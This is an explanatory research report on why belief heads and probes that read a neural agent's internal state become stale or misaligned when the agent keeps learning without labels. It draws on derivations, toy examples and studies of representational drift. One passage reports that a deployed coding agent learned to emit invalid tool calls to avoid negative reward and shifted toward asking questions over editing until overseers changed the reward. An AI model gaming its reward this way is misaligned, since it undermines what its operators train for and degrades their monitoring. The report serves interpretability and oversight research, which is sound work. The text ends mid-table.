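# When belief readouts go stale: heads and probes in agents that keep learning without labels

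## Belief heads, probes and the labels they depend on

An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, it also adjusts itself to collect more reward. Most agents see only part of their surroundings and must act on estimates of the rest. Researchers can read such an estimate by adding an extra output to the agent's neural network or by fitting a separate classifier to the network's internal activity. They train either readout on the true answers, called labels, which usually come from a simulator. If the agent keeps learning outside the simulator, where there are no labels, its internal activity changes while the readout stays the same. The readout can then go stale, because the information may move to where the readout misses it, the information may fade, or the readout may start to track some other fact.

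### Belief in a partially observable task

A task is partially observable when the agent's current observation does not determine every fact about the state of the world. For example, a robot rolling down a corridor with no camera pointing backward cannot see whether the door it just came through is locked. The agent can only estimate such facts from its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Its *belief* is this internal estimate, ideally a probability distribution over the possible states s given that history: b(s) = P(s | history).

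A good belief accounts for both the evidence and how the world changes on its own. Suppose half the doors in the building lock when they close. A door that locks clicks nine times in ten, and one that stays unlocked makes a similar click three times in ten. If the robot hears a click, the probability that the door is locked is, by Bayes' rule, 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. Suppose also that a caretaker silently unlocks any locked door with a chance of one in ten per minute. After a minute with no new evidence, the probability falls to 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

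A neural network does not do this sum in any identifiable place. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM (long short-term memory), compresses the history into a *hidden state* h, a vector of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next. The part of the network that computes h is the *trunk*, and the policy, the part that picks actions, works from h. If the robot has an estimate of the lock, that estimate is somewhere in h, mixed with everything else in a format that nobody chose. The estimate may also be missing, because a robot whose reward never depends on going back doesn't need one.

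### Head, layer and probe

The first way to get the estimate out is a *belief head*, an extra output beside the policy that takes the same h and predicts the labelled fact. Engineers train it together with the trunk by adding a term to the training loss, L = L_RL + λ·L_belief, where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and λ sets the weight of the belief term. The labels are used to train both the head to predict the fact from h and the trunk to encode information about the fact in h. This training with labels for hidden facts is called *belief supervision*.

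A belief layer sits in the path to the policy rather than beside it, so the policy acts on the layer's output. If the policy keeps learning, it can also learn to use the layer for other purposes.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a finished agent's hidden states, paired with the true answers. It is often a logistic regression p = σ(w·h + k), where σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the trunk, so it can detect information in the hidden states but can't add any. Even when a probe succeeds, the policy may not use the information it found. Where the difference between a head and a probe does not matter, this report calls both *readouts*.

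Researchers often score a readout by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Say a probe for locked doors gives two locked doors 0.9 and 0.6, and two unlocked doors 0.7 and 0.2. The locked door scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that gave every locked door 0.52 and every unlocked door 0.51 would reach 1.0, even though its outputs would be poor probability estimates.

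### A belief head in a gridworld

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) wanted to train an observer network to predict what other agents do and believe. They needed agents whose beliefs they could record, so they built some with belief heads. The agents moved through 11 × 11 mazes and saw only a small window around themselves, such as 5 × 5 squares. They earned reward for reaching a subgoal and then for picking up one preferred object of four.

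For each of the five items in the maze (four objects and the subgoal), the head used the LSTM's hidden state to assign probabilities to 122 options, which were the 121 squares and the option that the item was gone. The belief loss was the cross-entropy against the true state of the maze, which for each item is −log of the probability that the head gave to its true location. This loss is about 4.8 (log 122) if the head spreads its probability evenly, and about 0.1 if it puts 90 percent on the right square. Rabinowitz and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 2 and 5 for the belief loss. They also state that the reported beliefs do not cause the agents' actions, because the head is a side output from the hidden state that the policy also uses.

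When an agent in the mazes stepped on the subgoal, there was a one in ten chance that the four other objects would instantly change places. The head's reported locations changed if the swap happened in view, but if it happened out of view, neither the reports nor the agent's next action changed. The unseen case is weak evidence that the head tracked what the agent acted on, because an unseen swap adds nothing to the agent's history and so cannot change h or any output computed from it.

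Swaps that the agent can see are more informative, and the head's output matches the policy less closely in those cases. In one example maze, the agent's preferred object suddenly appeared right above it. The head's output changed at once, but the policy shifted only a little towards moving up and caught up one step later. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe agents with larger fields of view as often sluggish in this way. So even while labels are still available, a belief head and a policy that use the same hidden state can respond to a change at different speeds.

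### What the label is a label of

The label here is the true state of the world, which is not always what the agent believes. For the robot in the corridor, the two almost never match. The lock is either on or off, so the label is 1 or 0, but the right belief after a click is 0.75.

Training on such labels can still produce a proper belief. Over many corridors in which the robot hears a click, three quarters of the labels are 1. If the head outputs q in all of them, its average loss is −0.75·log q − 0.25·log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.75. So if the head has enough data and h has kept the click, the head learns to output roughly 0.75 after a click, even though every label is 0 or 1. This output is the best estimate of the world that the head can extract from h. It can differ from the estimate behind the agent's actions, for instance in a robot whose trunk stores the click but whose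 policy ignores it.

In episodes with an unseen swap, the label gives an object's new square, while everything the agent has seen points to the old one. For an object that the agent saw earlier, a well-trained head should keep at least 90 percent of its probability on the old square, because no swap happens nine times out of ten. When a swap does happen, the head incurs a large loss even though its report matched the agent's information. A test against the true state therefore measures both how good the agent's estimate is and how well the readout captures it, and a drop in the score could come from either.

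Errors in a head can also spread to models trained on its outputs. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their observer network on the heads' outputs, which they treated as the agents' true beliefs. They list access to other agents' belief states among the assumptions that break down in the real world.

### Labels written from inside the environment

The same idea now appears in agents built on language models. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, describe BCMAAC, a method that trains pairs of agents on tasks where neither sees enough alone. Each agent is a copy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In one Minecraft task, the two agents start on opposite sides of a gap and must build a bridge. Some pillars in the gap give support and others are dangerous decoys. Each agent sees only a few squares around itself, so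 it has to scout and tell its partner what it found.

A small recurrent network, the belief encoder, runs beside each language model. At every turn it receives a structured summary of what its own agent can see and has heard, updates its memory, and outputs a context vector, which goes into the language model along with the text history. During training, both agents' vectors also feed a critic, a network that estimates future reward. One head on the encoder predicts which of the candidate pillars are real supports, and another predicts which of four kinds of action the partner will take (place, scout, communicate or nothing).

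After each practice run, a labelling rule uses the completed run and the environment's internal state to produce labels for the facts that the agents could not observe. The loss for the pillars is a binary cross-entropy, masked to entries that are still unresolved or that the task requires. The loss for the partner's action is an ordinary cross-entropy. Their weighted sum is L_aux = λ_b·L_b + λ_p·L_p. The encoder, a small network, is trained on the sum of L_aux, the policy loss and the critic's weighted value loss, so it learns from both labels and rewards. At execution, the critic and both heads are removed, and each agent keeps its language model and encoder.

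BCMAAC combines a belief layer with belief heads. The context vector lies on the path to the policy, as in a belief layer, but the policy never receives the labelled probabilities. The method discards the heads, so anyone who wanted to read the agents' beliefs about the pillars during use would have to keep them. Chen and colleagues designed the method to improve play, with legibility as a by-product.

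Agents trained with the encoder played better. Their success rate at bridge building was 94.4 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for the same kind of training without the encoder. In a task with a simulated phone, it was 77.5 percent, compared with 59.2 percent. Success on the phone task was 70.4 percent with only the task-belief labels and 64.5 percent with only the partner-action labels. The bridge figures call for some caution because they come from three evaluation maps and five training runs, with standard deviations of about ten points. No variant has the encoder without labels, so the comparison cannot separate the labels' contribution to the gain over the baseline from that of the extra network.

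*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses the simpler design, in which a belief decoder and the policy share an LSTM state. The decoder predicts where teammates will move and how much reward they will collect. It is trained with squared error, which pushes its output towards the average, so if a teammate is equally likely to go left or right, the best prediction is that it goes straight on. The output is a belief only in a limited sense, because it doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. Huang and colleagues argue that training on reward alone could cause the hidden state to lose facts about teammates that don't directly affect an agent's own reward, and that training on the labels preserves them.

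### Why the labels end

Each of these projects relied on a source of truth that exists only in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues had the full maze. Chen and colleagues had the environment's internal state and, for their web search tasks, also datasets annotated with the evidence that supports each answer. Huang and colleagues need a central controller that observes every agent and generates the true values. In a real building, there is no record of which doors are locked at each second, and a real user's phone has no list of the steps that the current request requires. An agent that could consult such records would have little need to form beliefs about what they contain.

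Sometimes the correct label becomes available later, as when the robot turns round and tries the door. But these labels cover only the doors it tries, and a sensible robot tries the doors it expects to open. People can also label cases by hand, but this takes work and the labels arrive late.

*Label withdrawal* is the point after which the readout gets no more true labels but the trunk keeps learning. A *frozen readout* keeps the weights it had at that point. Label withdrawal does not occur in the three designs above, because learning and labels end together. The agent is fixed after training, so a head that was accurate when training ended still reads the same trunk later, even if the world has changed.

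### Why the learning may go on

Reward can remain available after labels run out, because a label records a hidden fact, while a reward only scores an outcome. Many deployed systems routinely collect such scores, including clicks, completed rides and accepted suggestions. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) use the term "measurable deployment" for situations where an agent has too little capacity or computing power to find an optimal policy for its world but still receives a trustworthy reward signal. They argue that such an agent should never stop learning.

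Behdin and colleagues base their case on four kinds of change after deployment. The agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. The surroundings also change by themselves, through seasons or worn joints. The people in charge revise the goals. And the agent meets situations that no finite training phase contained. A fixed policy gets worse under these changes until somebody retrains it, so its performance repeatedly falls and recovers. The researchers prefer an agent that decides for itself when and how to update. They grant that some problems don't require this, including checkers, which a program has provably solved.

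Their evidence is a small experiment with a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, and reports from companies. In 2021 Lyft deployed a ride-matching system that learns online, which it credits with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft's team said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran long alternating trials before the global rollout.

To the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively first, Behdin and colleagues reply that the world changes anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both have risks. That is a fair answer about performance, but it answers the objection less well for readouts. A probe validated on a fixed trunk stays validated as long as its inputs stay familiar, but if the trunk keeps learning, the validation starts to go out of date with the next update.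 Behdin and colleagues recommend that operators monitor performance, shifts in the data and safety constraints, but they don't include readouts of internal state.

An agent can also learn without reward. A network that learns to predict its next observation needs no labels beyond the observations, so this self-supervised learning can run wherever the agent does. Many developers prefer to fine-tune a deployed model every few weeks or months. Behdin and colleagues count even this periodic retraining as a learning rule. The schedule makes little difference to a frozen readout, because either way the trunk has changed since the readout was fitted to it.

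### A model that learns from live use

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this at scale. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should show it only when p exceeds 0.25. Cursor rolled out a new version and collected data for the next update every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

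To follow that rule, the model needs an estimate of p, which is a belief about a hidden fact, what the programmer is about to want. Jain supposes that the model forms this estimate internally, but says "we leave that up to the optimizer". He contrasts this with GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant in which an outside developer had found a separate logistic regression that apparently predicted acceptance from 11 surface features. Such a filter does not use the model's hidden states, so changes in those states cannot break it as they can break a probe.

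Whether the programmer will accept a suggestion is an unusually easy hidden fact to label, because the programmer reveals it within seconds. Cursor could keep collecting labels for a readout of p for as long as the product runs, at least for the suggestions the model shows. The key press doesn't provide labels for most other things one would like to read from such a model, such as its estimate of whether the code is correct.

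The company later extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that the company trains on real sessions because it can simulate a programmer's computer well but not the programmer. Each cycle takes about five hours and involves collecting billions of tokens of interaction, turning users' responses into rewards, adjusting all of the model's weights and running benchmarks before release. In a live comparison, 2.28 percent more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

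Composer sometimes learned behaviour that Cursor did not want. The training data at first left out invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to emit them on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until Jackson and colleagues, who were monitoring its behaviour, noticed the trend and changed the reward. A belief readout could go stale under these conditions, because a probe fitted to a Composer checkpoint in the morning could be applied to different weights by the afternoon. However, neither of Cursor's accounts mentions a belief head or a probe, so they do not document a case of this happening.

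## What further learning does once the belief loss is gone

The weights of a trunk trained with belief labels are a compromise between two losses. Withdrawing the labels removes the belief loss, so further training starts to move the weights away from that compromise. We can use elementary calculus to predict whether the readout's error will first rise or fall, but not how far it will go or what kind of failure will follow.

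### The first step after label withdrawal

Let L_task be the loss for whatever the agent goes on learning from, with or without reward, so that the training loss for an agent with a belief head becomes L = L_task + λ·L_belief. Let φ stand for the trunk's weights. Suppose that training with labels has continued until the trunk has settled at a stationary point, where the total gradient is zero. The two gradients with respect to φ then cancel:

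∇L_task + λ·∇L_belief = 0, and therefore ∇L_task = −λ·∇L_belief.

Now set λ to zero and let the trunk follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent in infinitely small steps. The weights move with velocity dφ/dt = −∇L_task, and at the moment of withdrawal this equals λ·∇L_belief. By the chain rule, the belief loss changes at the rate

dL_belief/dt = ∇L_belief · dφ/dt = λ·‖∇L_belief‖².

At first, the belief loss rises at the rate λ·‖∇L_belief‖², which is positive unless the gradient is zero, and the task loss falls at the rate λ²·‖∇L_belief‖². The belief loss therefore rises by 1/λ for every unit that the task loss falls. With λ = 0.5, the smallest weight that Rabinowitz and colleagues tried, a small initial drop in task loss raises the belief loss by twice as much.

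In a trunk with a single weight φ, suppose φ sets how strongly the hidden state encodes the lock, with L_belief = (φ − 1)²/2 and L_task = φ²/2. The task loss grows with φ because encoding the lock takes up capacity that the task could use. With λ = 1, training settles at φ = 0.5, where the belief loss is 0.125. After the belief loss is withdrawn from training, its value starts to rise at a rate of 0.25, as the formula gives. As φ decays towards zero, the belief loss approaches 0.5, four times its value before withdrawal.

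The derivation describes only the start of further learning, and common optimisers such as Adam can change the direction of the step by rescaling the gradient. It also holds the data fixed, but a reinforcement-learning agent changes which situations it meets when it changes its policy.

Engineers also rarely train to an exact stationary point. Away from one, the belief loss changes at the rate −∇L_task·∇L_belief, so it falls when the dot product of the two gradients is positive. The belief loss can then go on falling for a while without labels, because learning the task also improves the belief. Researchers in multi-task learning call gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) defines a point as Pareto stationary when some weighted average of the task gradients is zero. The cancelling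 condition above is a case of this, with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ).

In language-model agents, the policy loss can conflict with a prediction loss or leave prediction nearly unchanged. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained models that type commands into a computer terminal. Its loss has the same form, a policy-gradient loss plus λ times a loss for predicting the terminal's response. When λ was below 0.01, the prediction loss could fluctuate or rise while the policy loss dominated. At λ = 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into commands with predictable but useless output. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on reward alone raised its success rate on held-out tasks from 34.2 to 54.9 percent but barely changed its ability to predict terminal output. The comparison with belief labels is loose, because the terminal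 prints its response soon after each command, so the prediction target is always available during training.

### Facts that the task can hold in place

If the belief loss's gradient on the trunk is already zero at the stationary point, the task gradient there is zero too, so nothing initially pushes the belief loss up. This can happen when the trunk has spare capacity and the policy needs the fact as precisely as the head reports it. Only noise in the individual updates, regularisation (such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero) or new data can then move the readout.

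How far reward supports an agent's representation of a hidden fact depends on the task. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained small recurrent agents to steer hidden automata, simple machines that move between a few states as symbols arrive. The agent sees every symbol and chooses about half of them, but never sees the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In one family of tasks, the state is the remainder when a binary number is divided by k.

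Allchin compared agents that learned from reward alone with agents that also had a loss for predicting the true state, measuring how far a linear probe beat always guessing the most frequent state. With reward alone, the probe's margin over that baseline was 99 percent of its margin with the extra loss at k = 3, 52 percent at k = 5, and 31 percent at k = 11. The result was even lower in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), where removing an auxiliary loss for the agent's position left a decoder unable to predict position better than chance.

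These comparisons are between agents that never had labels and agents that always had them. They measure what agents can learn from reward alone, which may be less than what they can retain under it. At k = 11, the extra loss raised Allchin's agents' reward by 0.43 on a scale where optimal play scores 1. Allchin also took seven agents that had learned with the extra loss and shifted their hidden states along the direction that encodes the automaton's state. The agents switched to the predicted action in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random edits of the same size. If a policy already acts on a fact, losing that fact lowers its reward, which creates pressure to preserve the fact during continued learning even where agents would not have learned it from reward alone.

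Allchin's tasks also involve no uncertainty about the state, because the symbols determine it exactly. No published experiment appears to have withdrawn belief labels from a reinforcement-learning agent partway through training and then tracked the readout, so the size and duration of the first push are unmeasured in the setting where they matter most.

### Four arrangements of trunk and head

The effect of further learning depends on which weights still change. If the trunk is frozen, the readout still fits it, but its reports about the world can become wrong. Suppose the caretaker starts to unlock doors twice as often. A head that learned the old rate will report "locked" with too much confidence. The layers above the trunk may also keep learning and send the robot to corridors that the labels never covered.

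If the trunk learns while the head is frozen, the derivation applies directly. A linear head computes w·h + k, so a change Δh in the hidden state moves its output by w·Δh. *Keep Moving* (2023) points out that in classifiers that learn one task after another, changes parallel to an old readout's decision boundary don't affect its output, and only changes across the boundary can cause errors. In a hidden state with 256 numbers, 255 independent directions run parallel to the boundary of a linear head, so much movement can be harmless. But the first push after label withdrawal moves the hidden state across the boundary, because it reverses the belief gradient, which reaches the trunk only through w.

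A belief layer is more exposed, because policy gradients can change the readout itself. *LICORICE* (2024) describes a policy of the form π(s) = f(g(s)), where g predicts human-understandable concepts and f chooses the action from those concepts alone. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains the same kind of policy on L_RL + λ·L_C, where L_C is the error on the concept labels. With λ at zero, the action still depends on the observation only through g, but reward alone determines what g passes to f. Before the belief loss is withdrawn, both losses act on the layer's weights as well as the trunk's. The initial rise in the belief loss is therefore λ times its squared gradient over both sets of weights.

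Experiments with language show how intermediate outputs can drift when training rewards only the final result. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied agents that translate through an intermediate language and learn from the success of the final translation. Unconstrained policy gradients made the intermediate messages drift away from ordinary language. Adding a reward for natural-sounding messages preserved some of the syntax but not the meaning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes how the written reasoning of current language models can also drift when only the final answer earns reward.

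Training on reward alone does not always make a belief layer useless. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a language model writes out a belief about the state of a game, and a second model uses that belief to choose actions. Without the initial training on annotated beliefs or game-specific examples in the prompt, average accuracy on the tasks fell from 79.3 to 69.3 percent. The belief model in that version never had labels, however, and task accuracy does not measure whether its written beliefs were true.

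An engineer could instead keep training the head on its own predictions. If the head reports probability q, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the head's final sum is q minus the target. When the target is q, the gradient is zero, so this training doesn't change the head. When the engineer rounds the target to 0 or 1, the gradient pushes every report towards certainty. For the robot that hears a click, the correct 0.75 becomes a target of 1, and with enough training the head reports near certainty although a quarter of those doors are unlocked. The head's predictions contain no new evidence about the doors, but training on them can sometimes help the head adjust to a trunk that changes slowly.

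### Turning and shrinking a small hidden state

A hidden state with only two numbers, h = (s, c), is enough to show the difference between information that moves and information that fades. The first number is +1 if the door is locked and −1 if it is unlocked. The second is +1 or −1 depending on an unrelated fact, such as whether the corridor lights are on. All four combinations are equally common, and the frozen head outputs the sign of the first coordinate.

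Suppose further learning rotates every hidden state by an angle θ, so that the first coordinate becomes s·cos θ − c·sin θ. If the policy's weights on h rotate by the same angle, its outputs don't change. The frozen head's weights, however, stay fixed. Its margin, which is positive when the answer is right, is the first coordinate multiplied by s.

| Rotation | Margin when s = c | Margin when s = −c | Frozen head right | Frozen head's AUC | Fresh probe right |
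|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.37 | 1.37 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60° | −0.37 | 1.37 | 50% | 0.75 | 100% |
| 90° | −1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |

At 30° the head's answers are all still right, but the worst margin has fallen from 1 to 0.37. Past 45° the term with c is larger than the term with s, so the head's output follows the lights with the sign reversed and matches the lock only half the time, by chance. At 90° the output depends only on the lights, with full margin. A fresh probe is perfect at every angle, because h₁·cos θ + h₂·sin θ always equals s.

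Someone who saw only the head's outputs could not detect the change. At both 30° and 60°, the outputs are −1.37, −0.37, 0.37 and 1.37, each a quarter of the time, but every answer is right at 30° and half are wrong at 60°.

The example also shows when training on the head's own answers can help. If an engineer refits the head on its answers at 30°, those answers are all correct, so the new head recovers s with full margin and can stay correct after another 30° turn. If the first refit comes at 60°, the answers match the reversed lights, so the new head learns to report the lights with full margin.

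A fresh probe doesn't help when the signal fades. Suppose the angle is back at 0°, each coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and further learning shrinks the first coordinate from s to a·s. The sign of that coordinate is then right with probability Φ(a/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 97.7 percent at full size, 84 percent at half size and 69 percent at a quarter. The frozen head is still the best possible readout, because the second coordinate and its noise contain no information about the lock. The noise stands for variation in a real network's hidden state that is unrelated to the labelled fact.

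Shrinking the signal lowers a fresh probe's accuracy only if the noise doesn't shrink in proportion. Noise also makes the frozen head's accuracy fall gradually as the signal rotates. With the same noise and the signal at full size, a 30° rotation lowers the frozen head's accuracy from 97.7 to 88 percent, while a fresh probe stays at 97.7 percent.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reviews work that makes a similar distinction between forgetting in a neural network's representation and forgetting at its readout. In one analysis it cites, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a small amount of replay (retraining on stored examples from earlier tasks) reduced forgetting in the representation, but reducing it at the readout took more replay.

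### Why hidden states move when performance does not

Neuroscientists have found changes of the same general kind as a rotation that leaves behaviour unchanged in many animals. Neurons that respond to a familiar place or smell gradually change their responses over days and weeks while the animal behaves as before. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines *representational drift* as a change in a network's internal activity for a task without a change in performance on that task. The change must also accumulate, which excludes fluctuations that return to where they began. If performance changes too, the paper calls it learning or forgetting. For an agent with a stale readout, performance here means the policy's performance, because the readout's accuracy may collapse while the policy performs as well as before.

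Their account gives several causes. Many settings of the weights can solve a task equally well, and learning that continues after performance levels off can move between them. A new task can disturb the activity for an old one, and further practice on the old task then restores performance but not the original activity. In brains, connections between neurons also constantly appear and disappear. Weight decay and deliberately resetting weights have a similar effect in artificial networks, though on their own they would lead to forgetting.

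Engineers of recurrent reinforcement-learning agents already deal with hidden states that change during training. Some agents learn from stored experience, including the hidden state at the start of each stored sequence. Once the weights change, that stored state no longer matches what the network would compute from the same history. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) calls this mismatch representation drift and reduces it by running the network through a longer stretch of history before each training sequence. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) gives the option of recomputing the stored states before each pass over the data. Both remedies address outdated hidden states but do not update a frozen readout.

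Drift can continue after a network has nothing left to learn. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, traces one cause to inputs that the network has learned to ignore. The simplest case is a single layer, y = Wx, trained with Oja's rule. It learns to represent the m directions in which its n-dimensional input varies most and to suppress the rest. Any rotation of y represents those directions equally well, so the learning rule doesn't fix the orientation of y.

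At a solution, each input changes the weights by ΔW = η·W·x_rel·x_irrᵀ, where η is the learning rate, x_rel is the part of the input that the network represents, and x_irr is the part it ignores. If either part is zero, the weights don't change. When both are present, the input pushes the weights slightly off the set of solutions. Learning pulls them back to the set, but over many inputs their orientation changes. In a robot that has learned to ignore the wallpaper, the weights would get such a push whenever the robot saw a door and the wallpaper together.

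If the relevant directions have variance 1 and the ignored ones have a small variance v, the drift rate is approximately

D ≈ η³·v²·(m − 1)(n − m)/8.

Doubling v makes the drift four times as fast, and halving the learning rate makes it one-eighth as fast. The drift is a random walk, so the typical angle grows with the square root of the number of updates. A trunk that typically turns by 15° in a million updates would need about nine million to turn by 45°, where the frozen head in the example fails. The first push after labels are withdrawn has a fixed direction, so it does not rely on random steps adding up.

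Pashakhanloo found the same dependence on ignored inputs in three other kinds of network. In one, a two-layer network that learns from correct answers with weight decay, some drift remains even when v is zero. The predictions matched simulations, including some on images of handwritten digits. The mathematics covers linear networks with small learning rates, but a simulation of a small nonlinear network that learned to report a position on a ring agreed with the main result. Over millions of further updates, the positions its hidden units responded to changed, and they changed faster when the ignored inputs varied more. The similarity between the hidden states for any two positions stayed stable.

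These networks each had one task and a fixed stream of data. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested networks that kept learning new tasks. They trained an image classifier on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five classes of photographs, and a recurrent network with 256 units on 18 tasks from cognitive science. After every task, they gave the network the same held-out examples from the first task and compared its hidden states with earlier ones. They ran each condition on ten separately initialised networks.

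The image classifier learned a series of tasks under four rules. With no protection, it learned each new task but quickly forgot the old ones, in the sense defined above. With replay, it retained the old tasks best, yet the hidden states for the first task drifted further with each later task. The third rule trained the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, and the hidden states drifted by an intermediate amount. The fourth, elastic weight consolidation, penalised changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks. It kept the hidden states almost still, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

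This agrees with a prediction by van der Veldt and colleagues that rules that protect outputs or rehearse old examples allow drift, while rules that protect the weights work against it. Si and Qin did not match the four rules on how well they retained or learned tasks, so their comparison does not show how much drift each rule must cause.

The recurrent network is closer to an agent with a memory. With replay, its accuracy was at least 95 percent on almost every earlier task, but the correlation between its hidden states for the same trials, measured over the whole trial, fell to 0.59 between the first and last tasks. The correlation was about 0.63 for the units' average activity and about 0.43 for the time course of individual units. So a readout that depends on when particular units become active would be at greater risk than one that uses their average activity.

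A deployed agent combines two of these conditions. Its policy is still trained, much as it would be under replay, because the robot keeps encountering similar corridors and earning reward in them, but its belief head is not. The same change in the trunk can therefore be harmless drift for the policy and cause forgetting in the belief head.

The readout's position also matters, because later layers in the image classifier drifted faster than early ones under the rules that allowed drift, and a belief head usually takes its input from a late layer, the one that also feeds the policy. But a correlation of 0.59 does not determine how often a frozen readout will be wrong, since hidden states can move parallel to its decision boundary without changing its prediction. Measuring that error rate requires testing the readout itself. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023) attributes most of the lost accuracy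 in image classifiers to old readouts that no longer fit the hidden states.

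## Misalignment: the information stays but the readout misses it

A frozen readout can fail whether or not the hidden state still holds the fact. To check whether it does, an engineer can collect some new labels, fit a fresh probe to the current hidden states, and test both readouts on the same held-out cases. If the frozen readout fails and the fresh probe succeeds, the fault is *misalignment*, meaning the information is still in the hidden state but the old weights no longer pick it up. If both fail, either the information has eroded or a probe of that kind can't decode it.

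Many cases are a mixture. Let A₀ be the readout's score when the labels stopped, A_frozen its score now, and A_fresh the score of the fresh probe. The share of the loss that comes from misalignment is

(A_fresh − A_frozen) / (A₀ − A_frozen).

Suppose the AUC of the robot's probe for locked doors has fallen from 0.95 to 0.70, and a fresh probe reaches 0.90. Misalignment then accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25 drop, or 80 percent, and erosion accounts for the other 20 percent. The comparison is fair only if both readouts are of the same type and had similar amounts of training data. A large nonlinear probe could find information that the original linear readout never used, and a probe trained on too few labels could miss information that is there. The fresh probe also needs labels that a deployed agent lacks, so this test suits laboratories and occasional audits.

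### What a refitted classifier recovers

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used this comparison to separate forgetting in a classifier's output from forgetting in its hidden states. If training on a new task only reorders the numbers in the hidden state, each old head multiplies its weights by the wrong numbers and its accuracy collapses, although the network has lost no information. They therefore defined *representation forgetting* as the drop in the best linear classifier's accuracy on an old task, with the classifier fitted once before the new task and again after it.

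In one experiment, an image classifier learned five classes of photographs and then five others, with no protection against forgetting. The original head's accuracy on the first five classes fell from about 85 to 64 percent. A probe on the last block of layers scored 85.8 percent before the second task, and a new probe fitted afterward scored 80.1 percent. That is a drop of 5.7 points, compared with about 21 for the head, so misalignment accounts for about three quarters of the head's loss. In the earlier blocks, the refitted probes' scores changed by less than 1.3 points.

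A longer sequence of ten tasks did more damage. The accuracy of the first task's head fell from 82.2 to 20.8 percent, while a fresh probe reached 64.8 percent. In a network four times as wide, the old head's accuracy was about the same, at 21.2 percent, but a fresh probe reached 70.5 percent. The old head's accuracy therefore didn't reveal that the wider network had kept more information.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, objected that such figures make hidden states look more robust than they are. A fresh probe can do fairly well on a task that the network has never seen, because other tasks teach the network features of general use. They proposed to measure forgetting relative to what training on the task had added:

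(accuracy right after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy right after the task − accuracy just before it).

If a fresh probe scores 70 percent before a task, 85 right after it and 72 later, the absolute loss is 13 points, but the relative loss is 87 percent of the 15 points gained. On a sequence of 19 image tasks, Hess and colleagues found that the hidden states lost nearly everything they had gained from each task, much as the output did. The first few tasks were an apparent exception, but the information that survived from them was mostly what the other tasks teach anyway. When the researchers trained a copy of the network on the same sequence with one task left out, fresh probes for that task did almost as well on the copy by the end.

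If a fresh probe succeeds where the belief head fails, the information is in the trunk and the head is misaligned with it. But this doesn't establish that the trunk preserved what belief supervision taught it, since the task alone might have taught the same thing. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need a second trunk that learned the task without ever having belief labels.

### Concepts that seem deleted

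Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, applied the same idea to facts finer than the class of a photograph. At the end of a task they trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the classifier's hidden states. This network rewrites each hidden state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, where each number tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as fur or red objects. They call these patterns concepts, though the patterns need not match human concepts. The autoencoder then stays fixed while the classifier learns more tasks, so it works like a large set of frozen readouts.

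A concept counts as active for a task if its value exceeds its own average on at least 5 percent of the task's images. Filus and colleagues distinguish five outcomes for a concept that was active before further training:

| Outcome | Test after further training |
|---|---|
| Retained | The concept is still active when the fixed autoencoder reads the new hidden states |
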